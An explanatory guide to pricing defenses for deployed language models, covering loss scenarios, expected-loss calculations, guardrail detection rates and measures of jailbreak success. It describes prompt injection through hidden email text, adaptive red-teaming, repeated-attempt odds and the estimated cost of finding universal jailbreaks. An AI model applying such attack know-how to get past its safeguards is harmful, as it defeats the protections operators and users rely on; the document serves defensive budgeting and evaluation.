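# How to compare defenses for deployed language models by the security they add per dollar

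## Defenses, attacks and the meaning of marginal security

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and increasingly takes actions, in response to written instructions. Organizations deploy these models as customer assistants, coding tools and office helpers. Any of these deployments can cause losses. To reduce them, an organization can buy or build defenses, which are measures that make harm through the model less likely or less costly. Defenses also cost money, slow the service down and sometimes block legitimate work. To choose among them, an organization needs to know each defense's marginal security, which is the reduction in expected loss from adding it to the defenses already in place.

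### How a deployed model causes loss

A deployment includes a model and the software around it. The operator, the organization that runs the deployment, writes standing instructions called a system prompt. Users type requests. The surrounding software supplies documents, web pages or customer records, and may give the model tools, which are functions for searching an inbox, running code or issuing a refund. A model that uses tools to carry out a task for someone is usually called an agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, ties the risk of a tool to the data it can access, what it can change, and whether it can send information outside.

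The same model can therefore be nearly harmless in one deployment and cause large losses in another. Its behavior can also change with the deployment. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, behaved harmfully in 12% of cases as a chatbot and in 74% as an agent operating a web browser. Because a model's risk depends on how it is deployed, any estimate of loss has to be for a particular deployment.

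*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts the causes of loss into user misuse, outside attack and misbehavior by the model itself. Misuse covers users who direct the model to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. If the model's training leads it to refuse, a malicious user needs a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help anyway.

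Outside attackers mostly rely on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model will read, hoping to turn it against its user or operator. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger's email contains hidden text directing the user's email agent to forward sensitive messages to the attacker. Some writers also call it "direct" prompt injection when users type the malicious instructions themselves. In loss estimates, that case usually belongs with misuse because the user is the attacker.

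A model can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. Anthropic (2026), in a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an agent asked to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user wanted to delete only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent had permission for every deletion, and nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense.

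These causes matter for spending because a defense against one may do nothing about another. A jailbreak filter will not detect the overly broad deletion. A rule that lets the agent move emails to a recoverable folder but never erase them makes that mistake easy to undo, along with deletions caused by an attacker or a careless user.

### The main kinds of defense

Operators have seven main kinds of defense to choose from.

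- Safety training adjusts the model itself, so that it refuses harmful requests and gives the operator's instructions priority over text from strangers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge that current training methods are not robust enough to suffice alone.
- System instructions tell the model in ordinary language what its task is and what to decline. They influence what it tends to do but cannot guarantee it.
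- Input and output filters check requests before the model reads them, or answers before the user sees them. Some apply simple rules, some are small classifiers, and some are second language models.
- Activation probes are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal signals while it works. The model computes those signals anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a second model of similar ability can double the cost.
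- Permission limits restrict what the model can reach. An operator might allow it to read a database but not write to it, or let it run code only in a sealed environment.
- Approval prompts make the model wait for a person to confirm an action. They protect only as long as people read them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through.
- Monitoring after the fact means keeping logs, reviewing them and investigating alerts. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can stop a repetition or help recover what was lost.

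Filters and probes are guardrails, meaning separate checks that read a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. *SoK*, a review by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), classifies guardrails against jailbreaks by whether they act before, during or after the model produces its answer.

Security engineers also distinguish between probabilistic and deterministic controls. Training, filters and probes are probabilistic. They lower the chance that an attack or mistake gets through, but some always will. A permission limit is deterministic because no prompt can override it, though an implementation flaw can still defeat it. Often, its main effect is to limit the damage. A fair comparison must credit both the lower chance of harm and the smaller damage, so a count of blocked attacks is not enough.

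### From detection rates to expected loss

Vendors and researchers usually describe a guardrail by two rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the harmful items it doesn't flag are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. If the system then blocks one of these flagged harmless items, the user gets a false refusal.

A guardrail's detection rate and false-positive rate are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose 10,000 requests include 10 harmful ones, and a guardrail has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones.

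Most guardrails produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to act. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares two guardrails, each set to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set. At that setting, the team's probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and a second language model reading the text detected 72.7%. The comparison method is sound, but the team works for the company that built the probe, and language models supplied the probe's training labels. The figures will probably differ for operators with different traffic.

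Even a well-measured detection rate is not enough to calculate how many attacks succeed, because the model may refuse attacks that the guardrail misses. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes the guardrail and the model then produces harmful content. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their company's model and estimated that 8.27% succeeded without the probe and 0.56% with it, if every attack flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked. In 1,000 attacks, the probe would therefore prevent about 77 of the roughly 83 successes. Flagging any of the other 917 or so would prevent no further successes, because those attacks would have failed without the probe.

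To turn prevented successes into money, security economists use expected loss: the yearly frequency of a harmful event multiplied by its average cost, summed over all the kinds of event. Residual loss is the expected loss that remains after the chosen defenses are in place. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) gives a version suited to agents:

L = N × q × (1 − d) × l

Here N is the number of actions a year, q the share that are unsafe attempts, d the share of those that a control contains before they take effect, and l the loss from each one that escapes. In the paper's invented scenario, 1% of actions are unsafe attempts, each escape loses $200, and staff can review 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. In a deployment with 1,000 actions a day, or 365,000 a year, 3,650 unsafe actions would cost $730,000 without review. If staff review a random 600 of each day's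 1,000 actions, they contain only 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% of the unsafe ones, rather than 85%, because they never see the other 400 actions. This reduces the annual loss to about $358,000, so the review is worth about $372,000 a year before its own cost.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* uses a separate term for money recovered after an unsafe action. Recovery reduces the loss but doesn't prevent the action, so counting it as containment would overstate d.

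In writing on guardrails, "residual risk" sometimes means a probability rather than a sum of money. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that harmful content passes the check, which is the miss rate. Two deployments with the same miss rate can differ a thousandfold in residual loss.

Expected loss also doesn't account for risk aversion. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100,000, but most organizations would pay more than $100,000 to eliminate the 1% risk. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of AI deployment, therefore treats expected loss as a lower bound on the security cost for risk-averse organizations.

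### Average and marginal return

Suppose 100 attacks a year would succeed against a deployment with no filter. A first filter stops 80 of them for $10,000. A second filter stops 12 of the remaining 20 for another $10,000.

| | Attacks stopped | Cost | Cost per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 80 | $10,000 | $125 |
| Second filter, added to the first | 12 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Both together | 92 | $20,000 | $217 |

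The two filters cost an average of $217 per attack stopped, but the second costs about $833 for each additional attack it stops. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if a successful attack costs the organization more than that. At $500 per attack, the first filter alone avoids $40,000 of loss for $10,000, a net gain of $30,000. The two together avoid $46,000 for $20,000, a net gain of $26,000. The pair still pays for itself, but adding the second filter loses $4,000. At $2,000 per attack, the second filter is worth its $10,000 cost because the 12 extra attacks it stops would have cost $24,000.

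Return on investment, a common figure in business cases, can hide the same problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) computes it as the value of the risk reduction minus all costs, divided by those costs. At $500 per attack, the pair of filters returns 130%, but the second filter on its own returns minus 40%.

Residual loss also limits how much the next defense can be worth. With the first filter in place, 20 attacks at $500 each leave a residual loss of $10,000. A perfect second filter that costs $10,000 would only break even, so the organization can turn it down without testing it.

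A product's marginal security thus depends on where it is deployed and which defenses come before it. The second filter might also stop 80 attacks in 100 when tested alone, yet stop only 12 more behind the first filter because the two catch many of the same attacks.

Conventional cybersecurity follows the same rule. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016), which explains the Gordon–Loeb model of security budgets, advises investing the next $1 million only if it would cut expected loss by at least $1 million. It assumes that returns diminish because sensible managers take the most productive opportunities first.

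### What a defense costs

The $10,000 in the example has to stand for the full cost, which is more than the invoice. There are four kinds of cost to count:

- compute and fees, for running the check or paying a vendor to run it;
- waiting time, which Wang and colleagues measure as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it;
- staff time, for installing the defense, adjusting it and reviewing what it flags;
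- user friction, which includes false refusals, interruptions for approval, and the work people abandon or take elsewhere as a result.

Leaving out one measure can change which defense to choose. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defenses on six small open models for unsafe answers, refusals of safe requests, accuracy on ordinary tasks and use of tokens, the pieces of text by which providers bill. On safety alone, Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was clearly the best. It cut the share of unsafe requests that Qwen2 accepted from 15% to 0.5%. But it also made Gemma 2 refuse outright more than half of a set of safe questions that sounded sensitive. SmoothLLM avoided much of that over-refusal but used by far the most computation, because it runs several rounds for each request.

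Some defenses reduced security. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords each request before the model answers, raised the share of unsafe requests accepted by Llama 3.1 from 7.5% to 31.5%, so its marginal security on that model was negative whatever it cost. The models date from 2024, and the exact percentages will not carry over to current ones. The more durable finding is that a defense's effect depends on the model, since the same defense could rank first on one of the six models and near the bottom on another.

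### Assembling the estimate

No published study appears to measure how much loss each defense has avoided per dollar in comparable deployments, which is what an operator would ideally look up. Of the 92 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that propose or evaluate defenses for agents, only 18 report security, usefulness, token use and delay together, and 36 discuss cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms. The reported figures come from different tasks and hardware, and the survey warns against using them to rank defenses. Anthropic told the standards institute that agent security is improving but that there is no agreed way to measure by how much. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise says there is limited evidence that safeguards work in real-world conditions.

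Older branches of security have not solved the problem either. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, note that no authority collects the evidence and ranks ordinary cybersecurity controls by how well they work. Part of the difficulty is that a prevented attack causes no loss to measure. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) lists these invisible savings among the persistent obstacles to setting a security budget.

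An operator therefore has to build the estimate from its own records of losses and traffic, tests of the defense's effect, and price lists and staff hours for the defense's cost. The order matters because each step uses the result of the one before.

1. List the harmful events that this deployment could cause, and estimate the yearly frequency and average cost of each under the present defenses.
2. Measure how far each candidate defense reduces successful attacks and costly mistakes, using attackers who change their methods after seeing what it blocks.
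3. Price each candidate in full, with all four kinds of cost.
4. Drop any option that another equals or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. Rank the rest by the extra cost of each step up, divided by its extra effect.
5. Choose a first defense, then estimate again what each of the others would add to it.
6. Keep adding defenses while the next one avoids more loss than it costs. The total budget is the sum of what passes this test.
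7. Repeat the calculation with ranges in place of single figures, and check whether the same defenses still come out ahead.

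## Estimating the losses a defense could prevent

An operator needs loss scenarios to put a price on risk, because "prompt injection" and "reputational risk" don't describe events that anyone could count. The *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard* from The Open Group, an industry consortium, defines a loss scenario as a one-sentence story in which someone acts against something of value, leading to an observable event that costs the owner money. For a deployed language model, the sentence should state who acts, which input they use, what they reach through it, and what the consequence is.

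### Writing a loss scenario

Consider an invented online retailer whose support agent can look up orders, issue refunds and answer questions about products. Its list might include these scenarios:

| | Refund fraud | Data leak | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A dishonest customer | An outside attacker | Nobody with bad intent; the model makes a mistake |
| Through which input | A typed claim that a parcel never arrived | Instructions hidden in a file attached to a support ticket | An ordinary question about a cleaning product |
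| To reach what | The refund tool | Other customers' names, addresses and orders | A customer who relies on the answer |
| With what consequence | The retailer pays money it does not owe | The retailer investigates, notifies customers and may face fines and claims | An injury, and a claim against the retailer |

The input needs its own row because the person typing may not be the attacker. MIT CISR, an information systems research center, describes a hiring manager who pastes text from a compromised template into a model, passing on someone else's hidden instructions. A defense that looks only for suspicious users would miss this attack.

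Harmful advice is the hardest of these scenarios to write. Two practitioners in the FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* discussed how difficult it is to define the loss event when a model produces undesirable content. A wrong answer that nobody follows costs the retailer nothing. The Open Group says a loss must be observable before anyone can value it, so the event to count is the complaint or claim. This leaves out injuries that customers never report, which matter when setting the total budget.

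The Open Group also advises splitting a scenario when its attackers differ greatly in skill, route or frequency. A customer who tries a trick from a web forum and a gang that automates false claims should therefore have separate entries.

### Attempts, success and cost

To estimate how often a scenario causes a loss, the operator multiplies the attempts a year by the chance that each one causes a loss. With invented figures for the retailer's present defenses:

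| Scenario | Attempts a year | Chance of a loss | Losses a year | Average cost | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | $120 | $36,000 |
| Data leak | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | $1.36 million | $272,000 |
| Harmful advice | 20,000 | 0.005% | 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

For harmful advice, an "attempt" is any question where a wrong answer could injure someone. The 0.005% is the 0.5% chance of a dangerous answer multiplied by the 1% chance that such an answer leads to an injury and a claim.

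Since no defense can save more than the loss that remains, even a perfect fraud filter would lose money here at $50,000 a year.

Separating the factors also shows which ones each defense changes. Closing the accounts of known fraudsters reduces attempts, and a guardrail reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. A $50 limit on automatic refunds reduces the cost of each success, and may reduce attempts too, since fraud then pays less.

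### Annualized loss expectancy and FAIR

Security textbooks call the yearly figure annualized loss expectancy, or ALE. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives the usual formula:

ALE = single loss expectancy × annualized rate of occurrence

Single loss expectancy = asset value × exposure factor

The exposure factor is the share, from 0 to 1, of the asset's value that one incident destroys. If a fire would destroy 40% of a $100,000 server room and happens once in 20 years, the single loss expectancy is $40,000 and the annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is $2,000.

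Multiplying an asset's value by an exposure factor, the fraction of that value lost in an incident, works for property that a fire could damage but works badly for an AI support agent. The agent can cause a liability far larger than its own value, and the exposure factor cannot exceed 1. For most language model scenarios, estimating the cost of the event directly is better.

An ALE also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Risky Thinking's *Annualized Loss Expectancy* gives the example of a $10,000 loss that happens on average once every two years, for an ALE of $5,000. If the losses occur independently, about 61% of years have no loss, 30% have one and 9% have two or more, so no single year's losses total $5,000. The retailer's data leak is rarer, and about 82% of years would have none.

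Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, breaks the same yearly figure into smaller parts. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* defines them as follows:

- Contact frequency is how often a potential attacker comes into contact with the asset.
- Probability of action is the chance that contact leads to an attempt.
- Vulnerability is the chance that an attempt becomes a loss.
- Primary loss is the direct cost to the owner, such as lost working time, investigation and replacement.
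- Secondary loss is the cost of other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and departing customers. It has its own probability, because many incidents provoke no reaction.

Multiplying the first three gives the number of losses a year. The average cost of a loss is the primary loss plus the probability of a secondary loss times its average size. Suppose a leak costs the retailer $160,000 to investigate and repair, and there is a 30% chance of fines, claims and lost customers averaging $4 million. The average cost is then $160,000 + 0.3 × $4 million = $1.36 million, although most leaks cost far less.

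An analyst does not need to estimate every part. The Open Group recommends the simplest breakdown that gives an accurate and usable answer. The retailer can take its 300 refund losses from its accounts, but it has no history of leaks, so it has to estimate them from attempts and success rates. It also needs a separate success rate whenever it compares guardrails, because guardrails change that factor.

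FAIR helps analysts organize their estimates, but they must supply the estimates themselves. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) objects to a worked example that rated it unlikely that an office cleaning crew would misuse an executive's password, because the analyst had apparently done no research on cleaning crews. The objection is stronger for attacks on language models, which have a much shorter history. The Open Group partly addresses it by requiring a written reason and source for every estimate, so that readers can at least see which ones are guesses.

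The method also assumes that its factors are independent, which is often false for language models. When a working jailbreak spreads online, the number of attempts and the success rate rise together. Suppose the retailer sees 400 fraud attempts a month with a 1% success rate for eleven months. In the twelfth month, a new jailbreak brings 1,600 attempts, and 16% of them succeed. The year has 6,000 attempts and 300 successes. But the average of the monthly success rates is 2.25%, and multiplying that by 6,000 gives 135 successes, less than half the true number. The retailer should either divide total successes by total attempts or treat the surge as a separate scenario.

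### Where the numbers come from

The operator's records are usually the best source for frequent events that each cost little. Refund records, complaints and samples of conversations reflect its actual customers, permissions and existing defenses.

The same records contain very little information about rare events. Even if leaks happened 1.5 times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in two years, so two years without a leak cannot rule out a fairly high rate. Testing the agent can narrow the estimate of how often attacks succeed much faster than waiting for real incidents.

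AI incident databases, which mostly collect publicly reported cases, help an operator think of scenarios it has missed. They are much less useful for estimating frequency. Nobody knows how many deployments or conversations there were for each reported case, and unusual or embarrassing incidents are more likely to reach the press than routine ones. Many entries also omit the cost of the incident.

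Insurance terms can give an operator some help in estimating its losses. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year to cover a certain kind of loss, it presumably expects to pay out less than that on average. The deductible, limit and exclusions determine how much of a loss the operator must cover itself. In July 2026, the insurance trade publication Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions, so an operator should check its policy's exclusions before subtracting any insurance payment from its estimate.

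Court awards show what a mistake cost one defendant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 to a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The award excludes the airline's staff time and bad publicity, which may well have cost more. Awards are also a selective sample, because private settlements and abandoned complaints never reach judgment.

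### What breach surveys say about AI losses

The best-known loss figures come from an IBM-sponsored study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts each year. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The breaches cost an average of $4.99 million, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026).

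Several of the study's AI figures have little to do with deployed models. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed account of the study, gives an average of $6.04 million for malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI, for example to impersonate someone. Breaches involving AI tools that staff used without approval averaged $5.39 million. An operator estimating losses through its own model needs the figures for attacks on AI models and applications:

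| Type of incident | Average cost in the 2026 study |
|---|---|
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems | $5.25 million |
| Compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins connected to the AI | $4.37 million |

These averages rest on few cases. About 21% of the organizations, or roughly 126, reported an incident involving an AI model or application. The most common types of incident each affected 27% of those organizations, so the prompt injection average covers at most about 34. The previous year's sample was smaller. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of 600 organizations reported an AI incident, and 17% of those, or about 13, reported prompt injection. Among 13 organizations, a single $40 million breach would add about $3 million to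 the average.

The findings have other problems that a larger sample would not fix. IBM acknowledges that the researchers did not choose participants at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. They also did not test whether organizations that declined to take part had different costs, and they extrapolated costs instead of taking them from accounting records. Emerging Europe reports the same limits for 2026 and adds that IBM sells the kind of products the findings favor.

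The study also cannot show how often AI deployments are breached, because it included only organizations that had been breached. The 21% is a share of those organizations, so an operator that used it as its own yearly probability would probably overstate the risk by a wide margin.

The study also does not measure how much money a defense saves. Breaches cost an average of $4 million at organizations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, and $5.93 million at those that used none. But this difference may arise partly because organizations with better security programs are more likely to buy such tools and also contain breaches faster for other reasons. The study does not control for this.

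The 2026 data cover only data breaches, so they give the retailer a very rough cost for that scenario and none for refund fraud or injuries from bad advice. They don't include how often any of the three happens.

### Ranges and skewed losses

With evidence this thin, a single number conveys false confidence. The Open Group recommends a range that the analyst believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. To test the range, the analyst imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside it and a bet that pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it, while one who prefers to bet on the range can narrow it.

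How losses are distributed within the range matters as much as its endpoints. Most security incidents cost little and a few are ruinous, so the average cost is well above the typical one. Analysts often model these costs with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Under this distribution, costs are never negative, and very large ones are uncommon but possible.

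Suppose the retailer thinks that half of all data leaks would cost less than $200,000 and that 5% would cost more than $5 million. Those two judgments fix the whole curve. Its spread, σ, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two figures, divided by 1.645, the point on a standard bell curve that 5% of values exceed:

σ = ln(5,000,000 / 200,000) / 1.645 ≈ 1.957

Mean = 200,000 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $1.36 million

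The mean cost of a leak is almost seven times the median. Expected loss requires the mean, because the retailer has to pay for the expensive leaks too. At 0.2 leaks a year, the mean gives an expected loss of $272,000. The median would give only $40,000, about the same as the expected loss from refund fraud, and a retailer that used it could easily spend its budget on the wrong problem.

Under this curve, the most expensive 5% of leaks account for about 62% of the expected loss. Past incidents are therefore a poor guide to expected loss, even for an operator that has some. If it has recorded ten leaks, there is a 60% chance that none were in the top 5%.

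The result is also very sensitive to the upper figure. Raising the 95th percentile from $5 million to $10 million increases the mean to about $3.4 million, and lowering it to $2.5 million reduces the mean to about $650,000. The retailer should therefore put most of its estimating effort into the bad cases, by asking its lawyers about fines and counting the records the agent could expose.

This sensitivity can also make damage limits very valuable. Suppose a cap on how many records the agent can open lowers the 95th percentile to $2.5 million and leaves the median at $200,000. The cap would save about $141,000 a year, even though it prevents no leaks.

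The lognormal curve is an assumption, and a retailer whose losses cannot exceed some fixed amount should cut the curve off at that amount. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) also enters uncertain costs and benefits as distributions, then uses simulation to find how often an investment in a language model pays off.

### Common errors

The Open Group distinguishes an attempt from a loss, and a filter's savings depend on the losses it prevents. Suppose a filter blocks 4,000 of the retailer's 6,000 fraud attempts. Only 5% of attempts succeed without the filter, so blocking 4,000 average attempts prevents about 200 losses, worth $24,000 at $120 each. Guardrail dashboards often display the number of prompts blocked, but multiplying that number by $120 would give a saving of $480,000, more than thirteen times the retailer's entire yearly loss from refund fraud. The true saving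 may be lower than $24,000, because clumsy attempts are probably both easier to block and more likely to fail anyway, and some customers will rephrase a blocked request and succeed.

Double-counting usually starts with a list that mixes methods and outcomes. The FAIR Institute's *What's New about Generative AI Risk?* lists prompt injection and data leakage as separate scenarios. That is reasonable for a list of topics, but an attack that uses prompt injection to leak data would fit under both. If the retailer also adds "regulatory fine", it counts part of the same event a third time. To catch this, the retailer can check whether one incident could fit two entries. If it could, the retailer should merge them or state which one covers the incident.

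Average breach costs are easy to find and easy to misuse, because they come from large breaches. In India, for example, the average breach in the 2026 study exposed 39,500 records, according to IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026). A sports club whose booking assistant can reach 800 members' contact details should not use the average breach cost of $4.99 million as its loss estimate.

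Dividing by the number of records improves the estimate only a little. At the study's 2026 average of $192 per customer record, the club's leak would cost about $154,000. But some costs, such as hiring an investigator, hardly depend on the number of records, and a list of email addresses is less sensitive than medical files. IBM also warns against applying its per-record figures to breaches of millions of records, since no breach in the 2025 sample exceeded 113,000 records.

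The club would get a better estimate by adding up its own likely costs: hours of investigation, notices to members, legal advice, refunds and lost memberships. The survey is still useful as a checklist of costs to include. Lost business and the work of detecting and escalating a breach made up 63% of costs in the 2026 study, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), so an estimate that includes only fines and notices probably omits most of the loss.

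The club should also check what the assistant can access before treating the system as small. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. If the booking assistant logs in with an administrator's account, the loss estimate should cover payment records and staff files as well as bookings.

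## Measuring how far a defense reduces successful attacks

A guardrail lowers expected loss mainly by reducing the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Vendors usually support their claims about this reduction with a detection rate on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test prompts. But a guardrail that detects 90% of a benchmark's attacks will rarely prevent 90% of an operator's losses, and the gap can be large enough that the guardrail is not worth its price.

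### Why a detection rate overstates the effect

The benchmark may contain different attacks from the ones the operator faces. Wang and colleagues describe early filters that flag improbable strings of text, which work only against attacks that add unreadable characters to a request. Suppose such a filter catches 99% of unreadable attacks and 41% of attacks in ordinary language. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it detects 70% of attacks. If only 5% of a deployment's attacks are unreadable, it detects 44% there.

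Attackers also adapt. A benchmark prompt stays the same after a guardrail blocks it, but a person can reword it and try again.

Many blocked requests would have caused no loss even without the defense. The model might have refused them, the agent might have lacked the tool that the attacker wanted to use, or the answer might have been too poor to help. Operators should be careful about assuming that answers would have been poor. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance on average when jailbroken, but more capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced performance.

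Finally, some attackers go elsewhere when a defense blocks them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. Whether this counts as a saving depends on where the attacker goes and whose loss the operator is estimating. A retailer avoids the full loss if a fraudster gives up and robs another retailer, but avoids none of it if the fraudster succeeds through the first retailer's call center instead. The public is no safer if someone seeking help with a weapon gets it from a different model.

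### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per try can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
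| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Halving an attack's success rate per try from 1% to 0.5% nearly halves the chance that an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once. It reduces that chance by only 38% for an attacker who tries 100 times, and by about 8% for one who tries 500 times.

The chance of at least one successful attack matters most when one success does most of the damage. If one successful injection exposes the online retailer's whole customer database, later successes add little damage. In refund fraud, by contrast, every success costs the retailer another $120, so halving the success rate halves the expected loss, provided the number of attempts stays the same.

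Limiting the number of tries can be as valuable as a better filter. If each try has a 1% chance of success, stopping an attacker after 10 tries instead of 100 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 10%. A filter would have to cut the success rate per try about tenfold to achieve the same. The limit has to apply to the attacker rather than to each account, because someone who can open ten accounts still gets 100 tries.

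The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often wrong. Suppose half of all attackers want something the system will never give them, and the other half succeed on 2% of tries. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but only 43% of attackers succeed within 100 tries. However, attackers who learn from each refusal do better than the formula predicts.

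Repeating an attack just a few times can make it much more likely to succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in an early test by the UK government's AI institute, models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack five times. If the tries were independent, a 37% success rate per try would be enough to reach 90%.

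### Choosing a measure of attack success

Four measures are in common use, and they can rank the same defenses differently.

| Measure | What testers do | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a fixed set | Replay the same attacks against each defense | Cheap comparisons, and checks after an update | Omits attacks that people devise in response to the defense |
| Success against adaptive testers | Revise each blocked attack and try again | Estimating the risk from determined attackers | Depends on the testers' skill and budget |
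| Hours to a first success | Time skilled testers until an attack works | Judging whether an attack is worth the effort | Omits reuse, which may cost almost nothing |
| Successes per thousand attempts | Count successes over a stated number of tries | Calculating expected loss | Depends on which attempts testers include |

Fixed sets of attacks, such as the one in the guardrail benchmark BELLS-O, are useful for rejecting weak products. A defense that fails against old, public attacks will probably fail against new ones. But a good score doesn't show how well a defense will hold up against someone trying to beat it. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from programs that revised their attacks after each response.

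The choice of attacks makes a large difference even without this kind of revision, so a vendor could truthfully report very different results for the same model. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 selected by an experienced tester. It called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one or more of five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

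Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, although the adaptive programs sometimes broke that model. The two results are compatible because the adaptive study counted success on individual requests across ten categories of harm, while Timm and colleagues required one reusable attack and excluded adaptive methods because of their cost.

FAR.AI also expresses attacker effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures aren't market prices and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing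 models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

All of these measures also depend on who or what judges whether an attack worked. Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human reviewers and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in the sample. In 100 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5, the reviewers found no jailbreaks, but the grader flagged two. A 2% false-alarm rate hardly matters when half of all attacks succeed, but when the true rate is 0.1%, false alarms can outnumber real successes by twenty to one. Operators testing a strong defense should therefore have a person check every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

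### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts used a publicly known weakness to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Breaking the second system's safeguards required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

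The Star's more recent *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This test involved a different kind of misuse from the earlier 7-hour test, so comparing the two times doesn't show whether safeguards had become weaker or stronger.

The times vary greatly even within one model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into defenses. Some of the strongest systems have added separate monitoring, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A model's general ability had little effect. In data from a public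 attack competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

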